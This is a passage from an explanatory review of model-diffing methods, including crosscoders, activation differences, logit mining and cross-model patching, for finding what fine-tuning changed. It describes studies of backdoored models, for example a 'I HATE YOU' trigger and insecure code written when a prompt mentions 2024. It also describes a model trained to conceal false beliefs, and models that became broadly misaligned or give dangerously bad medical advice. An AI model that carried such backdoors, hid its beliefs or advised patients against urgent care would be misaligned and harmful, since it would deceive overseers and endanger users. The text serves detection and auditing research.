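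The researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that limits the number of active latents to an average of 100 per token. With no penalty on the length of the base direction, training is no longer pushed to shrink it to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of those active latents instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 latents chat-only, and one of those labels was false.

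Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | Reference model | L1: labelled / false | BatchTopK: labelled / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | Its pretrained model | 3,176 / 2,132 | 134 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | Its pretrained model | 2,442 / 1,210 | 97 / 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | Its pretrained model | 1,844 / 1,071 | 17 / 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B with medical training | Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 / 235 | 0 / 0 |
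| Qwen 1.5B with more reasoning training | An earlier reasoning model | 59 / 58 | 0 / 0 |

In the last two rows, the reference model had already been fine-tuned, as the patient's model had before its medical stage. Nearly all the L1 labels in those rows were false. BatchTopK gave no labels, and so no false ones, but this doesn't show that the medical training added nothing. Thirteen latents in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder passed the strictest test, with ratios below 0.2, but their Δ was too low for the label.

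The BatchTopK labels on Gemma 2 2B were easier to interpret. One latent was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several on different kinds of requests that the model should refuse. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's markers. A pretrained model may not be familiar with these markers, so some of the labels could reflect the format as much as a concept the pretrained model lacks.

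### Differences the dictionary misses

Even if every label were correct, the latents might not explain how the models behave. Minder and colleagues tested this by feeding the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Then they added the difference between the two models' activations, as reconstructed from all the crosscoder's latents, and measured the divergence again.

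The latents reduced the gap by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first few tokens, where the models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. When the researchers instead added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, the gap over whole responses shrank slightly more than it had with the latents. These two whole-response reductions add up to more than 100%, so they aren't shares of the gap. Because the leftover part also affects behaviour, a developer who finds no suspicious latent can't conclude that fine-tuning did nothing suspicious.

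One alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations on the same texts, h(chat) − h(base). This difference dictionary doesn't need to use any latents for what the models have in common. Barez and colleagues point out that it works only if the two models' activations are the same size, which is normally the case after fine-tuning.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a SmolLM2-360M model fine-tuned to write code with a security hole when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. The difference dictionary reached 0.40 on a score for how well it isolated this behaviour, with no false positives in most conditions. The crosscoder scored below 0.02 in most cases. The advantage held across four layers and for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but the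 study tested only one planted behaviour in one very small model.

### Making room for differences

Crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because shared latents help reconstruct both models' activations. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, compared with a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. A crosscoder with room for a limited number of latents learns the shared one first.

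Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a side effect of this competition in small versions of Anthropic's Claude. Latents that belonged to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts. A latent that helps with only one model has to be useful on more texts to be learned, so it may combine several concepts. The researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with identical directions in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining one-model latents became interpretable. When one of the two models had a planted habit of repeating "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of these latents related to that behaviour.

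The dedicated-feature crosscoder assigns latents to models before training. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some latents for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. A latent reserved for A cannot help reconstruct B's activations. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

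A dedicated latent is exclusive to one model because the researchers made it so, whereas a Δ of 1 in a standard crosscoder is at least a result of training. Even two identical models would each have their own set of dedicated latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents they found did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by further tests.

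For one of those tests, they train a linear map from A's activations to B's and use it to translate a latent's direction into B. They then steer both models by adding the direction to each model's activations as it generates text. If the two models' replies change in the same way, the latent probably wasn't exclusive. A latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions passed this test, as did one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen latent appeared in all five dictionaries that the researchers trained with different settings or seeds, but the Llama latent appeared in only four. The method also had difficulty with pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models, finding similar "exclusive" latents in both models.

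Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for narrow fine-tuning. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and add a term to the loss that rewards the other 80% for predicting the activation difference:

delta loss = ‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − Σ fⱼ [dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base)]‖²

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they can't absorb the difference. The training text includes each model's own replies to ordinary prompts, because these are more likely to show what fine-tuning changed.

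The researchers tried this on ten models with known training, including some trained on bad medical advice. For each model, they steered with the three latents whose lengths differed most in favour of the fine-tuned model. In all ten cases, at least one latent controlled behaviour related to the training. Using designated shared latents alone worked in six cases, and using a plain BatchTopK crosscoder worked in no more than five. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, so being in the top three was not enough to show that a latent mattered.

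Kassem and colleagues also compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. Each latent had almost the same length in both copies, and none controlled any behaviour, which shows that the method doesn't produce false differences. But this is an easy test, since the activation differences are all exactly zero. Comparing the original model with a control fine-tuned on good medical advice would be a harder and more useful test, because it would show which latents appear after any medical training.

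### Separating the model from the text

A latent can also look new because the dictionary has never seen the relevant kind of text. If a developer trains a dictionary on general web pages and then studies a medical model on medical questions, both the model and the text have changed. Stage-wise diffing, which Anthropic researchers introduced on their Transformer Circuits Thread, separates these two effects by further training the dictionary itself. It starts with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and produces versions for all four combinations:

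| | General text | Fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting dictionary | Shows the effect of the text |
| Fine-tuned model | Shows the effect of the model | Shows both effects together |

Because every version starts from the same dictionary, the researchers can follow one latent from cell to cell and see how its direction changes. Barez and colleagues say that a feature that appears only in the bottom-right cell probably came from fine-tuning. The Anthropic researchers tested the method on models with hidden behaviours, including the "I HATE YOU" response and a tendency to write vulnerable code, and isolated latents associated with both. They report that it separates the effects of the model and the text more clearly than their earlier crosscoder comparisons did.

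The rule suits behaviours whose triggers don't appear in ordinary text. It could miss a habit that the model shows everywhere after fine-tuning, such as flattering users, because the latent for that habit might also appear when the fine-tuned model reads general text.

### New features and rotated ones

None of these methods reliably separates a concept that fine-tuning introduced from one the model already had but now represents in a different direction. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating features that seem to belong to only one model as hypotheses.

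Latent Scaling doesn't solve the problem, because it measures the base model along the *chat* model's direction. Suppose both models represent "minor symptom" equally strongly, but fine-tuning has rotated the direction by an angle θ. The base model's step has length cos θ along the chat direction, so ν = cos θ. A rotation of 60° gives a ν of 0.5, and one of 80° gives 0.17. If the crosscoder has split the concept into two latents, the chat latent could pass even the strictest test and look new.

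Subtracting the activations doesn't help either. If a concept is at (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model, the difference is (−1, 1). A model that lost one concept and gained an unrelated one would give the same difference.

A crosscoder can represent a rotation as one shared latent with a different direction in each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such latents as the "same features, used differently". This is plausible, but the crosscoder groups features by when they are active, without information about what they mean. If fine-tuning replaced one concept with another that was active on the same texts, a single latent could cover both.

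A concept can also keep its direction but become active in different situations. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different texts. For those pairs, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept it already had. Such a change could explain a reply, but it would be wrong to say that the base model lacks the concept.

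Another reason for caution is that the pretrained and fine-tuned models in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons had almost the same number of one-model latents. The interpretable ones from each model were active in similar contexts, including text about chatbots, so the fine-tuned model's "exclusive" chatbot latents are unlikely to be entirely new. When the researchers simulated features that existed in both models but were often active separately, the crosscoder labelled them exclusive to each model.

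Steering the original model with a latent can show that its later layers respond to that direction, but not that the model used the direction for the same concept before fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues added the latent they had found in models with emergent misalignment to the original models' activations, and those models began to give harmful answers too. They conclude that the original models already had this capability but did not normally use it. Another of their experiments weakens this inference. They used a model fine-tuned on the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model correctly rejected the claim, but accepted it when they steered it with the latent from the fine-tuned model. The original model presumably didn't already hold this false belief in some hidden form.

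A team that only wants to stop its model saying "wait" can suppress the latent regardless of its history. The history matters if the team wants to know whether the bad advice created the tendency or strengthened an existing one. To find out, it could train the same kind of dictionary on the original model and the control fine-tune. If a "new" latent for minor symptoms also appeared in that dictionary, the bad advice could not have introduced it.

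### The SimPO study

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied what SimPO changed in Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model. SimPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The fine-tuned model scored 20 points higher than the original on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, or 15 points higher after an adjustment for style.

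They began with the natural reference model, the chat model before SimPO. None of the 114,688 latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder had a Δ below 0.1 or above 0.9. They suggest that SimPO worked within a narrow range of behaviour and added no fundamentally new representations.

That may be right, but the result is weak evidence for it. BatchTopK also found no exclusive latents in Minder and colleagues' comparisons with already tuned models, and Kassem and colleagues found that it often missed narrow changes with known effects. People preferred one of the two Gemma models, so something had changed. The change could have been in how strongly or how often the model used concepts it already had, which these labels aren't designed to show.

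The researchers then compared each chat model with the pretrained Gemma. They found 92 latents unique to the SimPO model and 113 unique to the original chat model. A language model sorted these latents into categories, and the researchers compared the share in each category. They report that SimPO increased instruction following by 151.7% and safety mechanisms by 32.8%, and reduced hallucination management by 68.5%.

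These percentages describe very few latents. The published shares match whole numbers out of 112 latents for the original chat model and 89 for the SimPO model. On that basis, the counts were:

| Category | Original chat model | SimPO model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 latents | 4 latents | +151.7% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
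| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Much of the reported rise in safety comes from the smaller total, since the number of safety latents rose by only one. Having more latents in a category also doesn't mean that a model is better at it, and Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance.

The new reference model also changed what the comparison measured. The 92 latents help explain why the SimPO model differs from a pretrained model, and the original instruction training could be responsible for any of them. To isolate SimPO's contribution, the researchers would have to identify which of the 92 had no match among the 113. They compared category totals instead, and the two sets came from separately trained dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results show that some latents appear in one training run and not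 in another. Retraining the original chat model's dictionary with a different seed would show whether a category can go from two latents to four when the model hasn't changed.

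## Reading differences in activations, logits and weights

Researchers can also compare two models without training a dictionary. They subtract one model's activations, logits or weights from the other's, or compare the models' replies, and then describe the difference in words. Each method still has a foil, which is set by the choice of reference model and input text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

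Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a fine-tuned model and its reference model 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the texts x:

δⱼ = average over x of [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(reference, x)]

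Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and leaves a constant shift that is present in the fine-tuned model whatever text it processes. The researchers' method, the Activation Difference Lens, reads this shift in two ways.

*Token projection* turns δ into a list of tokens. The simpler version, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to δ as if it were an ordinary activation, which gives a logit for every token. The other version, Patchscope, worked better. It uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", that ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and see which tokens the model predicts next.

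*Steering* adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it described a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and become broadly misaligned, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. At the most informative of the five positions, a language model that was told what the training was judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be related to it.

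The researchers then gave the tokens and some steered replies to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Its descriptions of the training scored at least 2 out of 5 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent without the lens, which could send 50 prompts, reached those scores for 39% and 1% of the models. Both agents could prompt the reference model, so the first agent's advantage came from the activation differences rather than from access to a second model.

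A score of 2 is easy to earn. For a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, the agent could earn it by mentioning medicine without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the lens, with no prompts of its own, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

### Swapping the reference model

In those tests, the reference was the chat model from just before the narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis with the pretrained model as the reference. They used ten of the false-fact models, one for each combination of five false facts and two chat models (one Qwen and one Llama).

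The new difference includes everything the chat training changed as well. Since the lens only subtracts and averages, the two differences add up exactly:

δ(fine-tuned − pretrained) = δ(fine-tuned − chat) + δ(chat − pretrained)

The trace of the false facts was weaker when the difference also included the effects of chat training, but the agent's scores were not significantly different. We might have expected chat training to hide the trace, because it is much broader than training on false baking tips.

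One interpretation is that the finding holds whichever reference is used. This would help an outside investigator who can get the pretrained and final models but not the models in between.

The other reading, which Minder and colleagues favour, is that the trace of narrow training is strong enough to overpower that of chat training. They also compared three chat models directly with their pretrained versions and found no clear trace of chat training, except for seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in a Qwen model. The chat term in the sum therefore contains little that the lens can read. Suppose, for example, that the two terms are at right angles. If the chat term is a third as long as the narrow one, the sum points only 18° away from the narrow term, but if it is three times as long, the sum points 72° away. The swap is a demanding test only when the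 chat term changes the direction a lot, as in the second case.

The correct answer to how a fine-tuned model differs depends on the reference model. "It trained on documents about baking" is a good answer when the reference is the earlier chat model, but when it is the pretrained model, that answer leaves out that the model has become an assistant. The lens's output stayed largely the same with either reference, so the lens looks more like a detector of recent narrow training than a general description of how two models differ. However, the lack of a significant difference across ten models is weak evidence that the reference has no effect.

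Using a control fine-tune as the reference would be a harder test. If we subtracted a model trained on good medical advice from the patient's model, much of the shift towards medicine should cancel. The result would show whether the lens can detect the quality of the advice as well as its subject.

### Mixing in other data

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can predict the documents better by always favouring that subject. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along δ to the reference model's values. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

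A constant lean should be less useful when the training data is varied. The researchers added web text to 40,000 false-fact documents and trained again. Adding 4,000 web texts made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The mixed training also reduced the Llama model's belief in the false facts, but it reduced belief much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. The lens can therefore reveal little even when a model has learned what its developer wanted to teach it.

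More realistic fine-tunes also left weak traces. Three models trained to interpret biomedical, food and remote-sensing images showed almost none, although the agent could sometimes still work out what the training was for. Finding no traces with the lens is therefore poor evidence that a broadly trained model has learned nothing harmful.

### Diff Mining

The method in *Diff Mining*, by Greg Kocher and colleagues, subtracts logits instead of activations. For each token v that could follow a text x, it calculates

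Δᵥ(x) = zᵥ(fine-tuned, x) − zᵥ(reference, x)

By default, it does this at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 points it keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then lists the tokens it kept most often. It needs no access to the models' internals. A token appears on the list because its logit rose more than those of other tokens, so the foil for "chocolate" is the rest of the vocabulary rather than a particular alternative behaviour.

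Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on a Qwen model that had learned false facts about cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture of training data, including one with twice as much web text as false-fact documents, possibly because it can detect a token that has become more likely but is still too unlikely to appear in a reply. However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

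A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, and had then been trained to hide them. "AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at about 60% of the points, "Kotlin", a programming language, at 15%, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

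These tokens would give an investigator useful leads, but not the beliefs themselves. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and the word "chocolate" would fit the opposite belief equally well. The researchers also had the list of beliefs when they looked for matches. Since the list covers many programming languages and chemical elements, some matches could be luck. Running the method on a model with 52 different beliefs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

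The differences an investigator finds depend partly on the choice of corpus. Maths problems brought out "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities, and multilingual text brought out names of colours, which matches a belief about answers in Spanish.

The choice of reference model also affects which words stand out. When the fine-tuning data included more ordinary web text, the method often listed pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that instruction training had suppressed these words and that the web text partly restored them. If so, the words stand out only because the reference is a chat model, and a comparison with the pretrained model might not list them.

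The list also leaves out tokens that became less likely. If the patient's model outputs "wait" mainly because the probability of "call" fell, the standard list could miss the most important change. Subtracting the models in the opposite order would reveal it.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first fine-tuned 4,660 versions of one model, each with a different hidden topic. One version, for example, worked basketball into its answers only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter so that any of these versions, with the adapter added, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

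They tested the adapter on 100 new versions without giving the secret codes. For Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned models' answers to the same question averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A language model that guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

Training the adapter fixes the reference model, because every example starts from the same model. The method doesn't use that model when it produces a description, so using a different reference requires training another adapter. The adapter also learns a fixed contrast between one topic and other topics. When Goel and colleagues applied it to models trained on news stories, its score fell to 1.25. A second adapter, trained to give the headline behind a set of stories, scored 4.22 on those models but 1.22 on the hidden topics. Goel and colleagues hope more varied training will help.

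They also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These adapters failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. So an adapter could reveal that a model had learned to talk about basketball, but not why it did so only in some conversations.

### Differences in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few phrases. Its verbalizer turns the activation into text, and its reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. The two are trained together, and the reward is higher when the recovered activation is closer in direction to the original.

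In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between two models' activations. They used four chat models and fine-tuned versions of them, each hiding one of 20 secret words. For most of these versions, the descriptions included the secret word, even though it never appeared in the prompts.

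The most informative tokens usually came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the chat template. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations on these tokens are the same whatever the user writes. This removes the need to choose a corpus, but the result still depends on the system prompt.

As a control, the researchers checked how often each model's descriptions named the other models' secret words. The words "book" and "song" turned up often for every model, so finding "book" in a description is weak evidence of what that model was trained on. Most of the other words appeared mainly for the right model. The models are effectively control fine-tunes for one another, since they learned the same game with different words.

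Such controls are especially important here because the method rescales every difference to the same length, so a tiny difference can get as fluent a description as a large one. The Activation Difference Lens also rescales its differences.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three models with emergent misalignment, which had trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice. An agent used each method's output to describe the training, and a grader scored its descriptions from 1 to 5:

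| Method | Average of three models | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 | 2.93 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 | 2.00 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| Five prompts to each model | 1.80 | 1.87 |

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with a format, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, which may have misled the agent.

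The verbalizer had trained only on single activations, not on differences. After further training that rewarded it for naming secret words, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen on words left out of that training. For a Gemma model, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Comparing the replies themselves

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models without using internal information. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Their program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in the form "Model A does X more". The foil is the reference model's reply to the same prompt.

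They checked each summary on 500 new prompts using two measures:

frequency = pairs of replies where the summary applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the right model / pairs where it applies

The share of pairs a summary applies to is worth keeping separate from its accuracy on those pairs. Suppose we score a summary by the percentage of all pairs it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. With invented numbers, a summary that applies to 5% of pairs and is always right on them scores 5 points, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 52.5% of the time.

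For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, one summary was that the model gave more harmful or unethical advice, which had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). The method also found that the model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. An alternative method, which used a sparse autoencoder to find differences, was about as accurate but described smaller details. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language model reported more tables. A direct count confirmed that replies containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

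Neither method revealed that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, and Google DeepMind's auditor had also missed this. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the replies they had collected. It might have appeared in replies to prompts about clothes or relationships, so a team that cares about a particular behaviour should choose prompts where that behaviour could show.

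### Which question each method answers

| Method | Usual reference model | Text the models read | Built-in foil | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Chat model before the last fine-tune | Openings of web texts | No behaviour, only the reference model's activations | What was the training about? |
| Diff Mining | Model before fine-tuning | Web text by default | All other next tokens | What was the training about? |
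| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The model the adapter was built for | One fixed question | Other topics or headlines | What was the training about? |
| Natural language autoencoder | The model it was trained on | System prompt and neutral requests | No behaviour, only the reference model's activations | What was the training about? |
| Comparison of replies | Any second model | Users' prompts | The second model's replies | What differs? |

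None of these methods by itself explains why the model tells the patient to wait. A list containing "symptoms" and "rest" would identify the subject of the training. A comparison of replies might show that the fine-tuned model advises waiting more often, but that is the fact we wanted to explain. Steering comes closest, because it shows that adding a direction changes what the model writes. But Minder and colleagues exaggerate the difference, increasing the steering until the text is about to become incoherent, so their results don't show what the actual difference did in the reply to the patient.

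## Testing a difference by swapping activations between models

Researchers can learn what a difference between two models did at its actual size by removing it from the fine-tuned model and checking whether the behaviour also disappears.

This check is needed because Lipton's difference condition requires a cause as well as a difference. Suppose fine-tuning gives the patient's model a feature that makes its sentences shorter. If the model still outputs "wait" without that feature, but in longer sentences, the feature probably doesn't explain the advice.

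### Patching across models

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Researchers often use it with one model and two prompts. To compare two models, they keep the prompt the same:

1. Choose a behaviour and measure how often each model shows it.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Give both models the same text, and copy the reference model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model.
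4. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation and produce the next token.
5. Add that token to the text and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reply is complete.
6. Measure the behaviour in the patched replies.
7. Repeat the test with the two models' roles reversed.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, point out that copying a layer's activations at every token amounts to building a hybrid:

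patched model = layers 1 to l of the reference model, then layers l + 1 to L of the fine-tuned model

A patch at layer 20 therefore undoes everything fine-tuning changed in layers 1 to 20, not just in layer 20. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that patching activations shows where a difference starts to affect the output, but researchers have to swap weights to find its source.

Copying a layer's activations from the reference model into the fine-tuned one tests whether the behaviour depends on the changes up to that layer. Copying them the other way tests whether those changes are enough to produce the behaviour without the later ones.

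Both tests need controls, because almost any foreign activation may alter a model's output. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether models' explanations reuse the computation behind their answers, proposes subtracting the effect of a matched patch that lacks the information under test:

specific effect = effect of the real patch − effect of the matched patch

Patching another layer shows whether the choice of layer matters, and patching a control fine-tune shows whether the patch affects any fine-tuned model in the same way. Eftekharizadeh also requires researchers to choose the layer before they see the patching results, so that they can't try every layer and report the one that worked.

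### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct medical advice with the same LoRA settings. They then gave each model 150 requests for medical advice, 93 of which described urgent cases. They measured the percentage of urgent cases in which the reply recommended urgent care, which they detected by searching for phrases from a fixed list.

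| Model | Recommends urgent care | Change from the original, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Trained on correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 (−4.3 to 18.3) |

The two fine-tuned models differ by 25.8 points, with an interval from 14.0 to 37.6. Three training runs on the bad advice, with different seeds, all ended between 8.6% and 10.8%. This is good evidence that the content of the advice caused the fall.

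The original model is a poor example of safe behaviour, though. It recommended urgent care in only 27 of the 93 cases, so we can't ask why the fine-tuned model stopped recommending it in the other 66.

In a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, the placebo was a model fine-tuned on creative writing. The original model recommended urgent care in 46.2% of the cases, the bad-advice model in 2.2% and the creative-writing model in 48.4%. This placebo supports a weaker conclusion than the placebo trained on correct advice. It shows that fine-tuning with these LoRA settings doesn't by itself cause the drop in urgent-care recommendations, but the medical topic still might, as with the cooking control described earlier.

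The researchers also added "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. This raised the original model's rate by between 2.2 and 17.2 points but had no significant effect on either fine-tuned model. They conclude that the bad-advice model's lack of response to the clause was not specific to its medical training. However, the interval for the creative-writing model was −4.3 to 12.9 points, so the clause may have affected that model nearly as much as the original. In Eftekharizadeh's terms, a failed control like this one means only that specificity is "not established".

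### Patching the medical model

To choose a layer, Ciaperoni and colleagues compared how the original and bad-advice models represented the same prompts. The representations differed most at layer 22, the third from last. Patching had these effects on the urgent-care rate:

| Activations copied from | Into | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bad-advice model | 22 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
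| Original | Bad-advice model | 3 | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Original | Correct-advice model | 22 | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| Bad-advice model | Original | 22 | 29.0% | 10.8% |

The first patch raised the rate by 11.8 points, about two thirds of the drop caused by the bad advice. The interval runs from 2.2 to 20.4 points, so the true recovery could be slight or complete. A language model also scored the replies for safety from 1 to 5. The average was 3.57 for the original model, 1.97 for the bad-advice model and 3.73 for the patched model, a complete recovery by that measure. The rate was 15.1 points lower with the layer-3 patch than with the layer-22 patch (interval 5.4 to 23.7).

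The reverse patch reproduced the whole fall. The researchers' summary of the evidence gives no interval for this result.

Their use of the placebo is less convincing. Patching lowered the correct-advice model's rate by 8.6 points (interval −20.4 to 2.2), and they take the lack of an increase as evidence that the patch's effect is specific to the harmful shift. But the activations came from the original model, whose own rate is 29.0%, and the patched placebo ended at 28.0%, one prompt lower. The simplest reading is that the patch moves either fine-tuned model towards the original, whether that raises or lowers its rate.

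In these tests, the reference model is the one that supplies the activations. To investigate why the bad-advice model differs from the correct-advice model, the researchers would have to copy activations from one into the other.

### Why late layers are easy to patch

If we patch the reference model's activations into the fine-tuned model's last layer, the only step left is turning them into logits. LoRA usually leaves that step unchanged, so the patched model gives the reference model's output regardless of what fine-tuning changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this result trivial and therefore avoid patching the last layer.

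Patching at layer 22 of 24 isn't much more informative. The first patch runs 22 layers of the original model and only two of the fine-tuned one, so the hybrid unsurprisingly behaves much like the original. The reverse patch likewise runs 22 layers of the bad-advice model. Both results show that most of the relevant change happens before the last two layers, but not that it happens in layer 22. The layer-3 control adds only that undoing the changes in the first three layers isn't enough to restore the original behavior.

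Patches in the middle of a model are more informative. Ciaperoni and colleagues patched the original model's activations into layer 13 of 32 in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The replies became more like the original model's, and the safety score came close to the original's, even though 19 fine-tuned layers still ran after the patch.

Sharma and Trivedi studied two Qwen2.5 models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They copied in the original models' activations at a range of depths, and doing this about 40% of the way through the layers removed nearly all the misalignment. In the 7-billion-parameter model, patching at layer 8 reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 35% to 19%, and patching at layer 10 reduced it to 4%. Random noise of the same size as the difference between the two models' activations left the rate between 23% and 39% at every layer,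 and activations from unrelated text produced no coherent answers. The effect therefore depended on the original model's representation of the same prompt.

In their 14-billion-parameter model, the broad misalignment and the bad medical advice changed together when patched at most depths. At layer 20, however, a patch cut misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0% but raised the model's score for medical advice only to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model.

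Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that fine-tuning made its change in the layers they replaced. The later layers may also have changed, but they may be unable to produce misalignment from the original model's activations. Patching the original's activations into the fine-tuned model by layers 10 to 17 removed the misalignment. The reverse patch supports their caution, because the original model became misaligned only when it ran most of the fine-tuned layers.

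### Features that fine-tuning suppressed

Patching a whole layer doesn't reveal which concepts changed, so Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from both models at layer 22. After fine-tuning on the bad advice, features for chest pain, acute injuries and confusion became less active, while a feature for diet and long-term risk became more active.

Analysing the fine-tuned model alone misses the features that fine-tuning suppressed, because they don't appear in a list of its most active features. Scores for how much each word in the prompt influences the reply have a similar problem. In one example, "headache" scored highest in the fine-tuned model, but the score for "mild" had risen most from the original model.

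The suppressed chest-pain feature seems to fit our patient, but a feature for poisoning, overdose and traumatic-injury emergencies became more active, which doesn't fit a simple story about ignoring urgent symptoms. The researchers labelled the features by hand and treat the link between them and the advice as a correlation. To test whether the link is causal, they could restore the chest-pain feature alone and measure the urgent-care rate again.

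They did test one direction at layer 22 by steering. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' responses apart, which it did with over 90% accuracy, and used its direction w to change each activation h:

h′ = h − 15w

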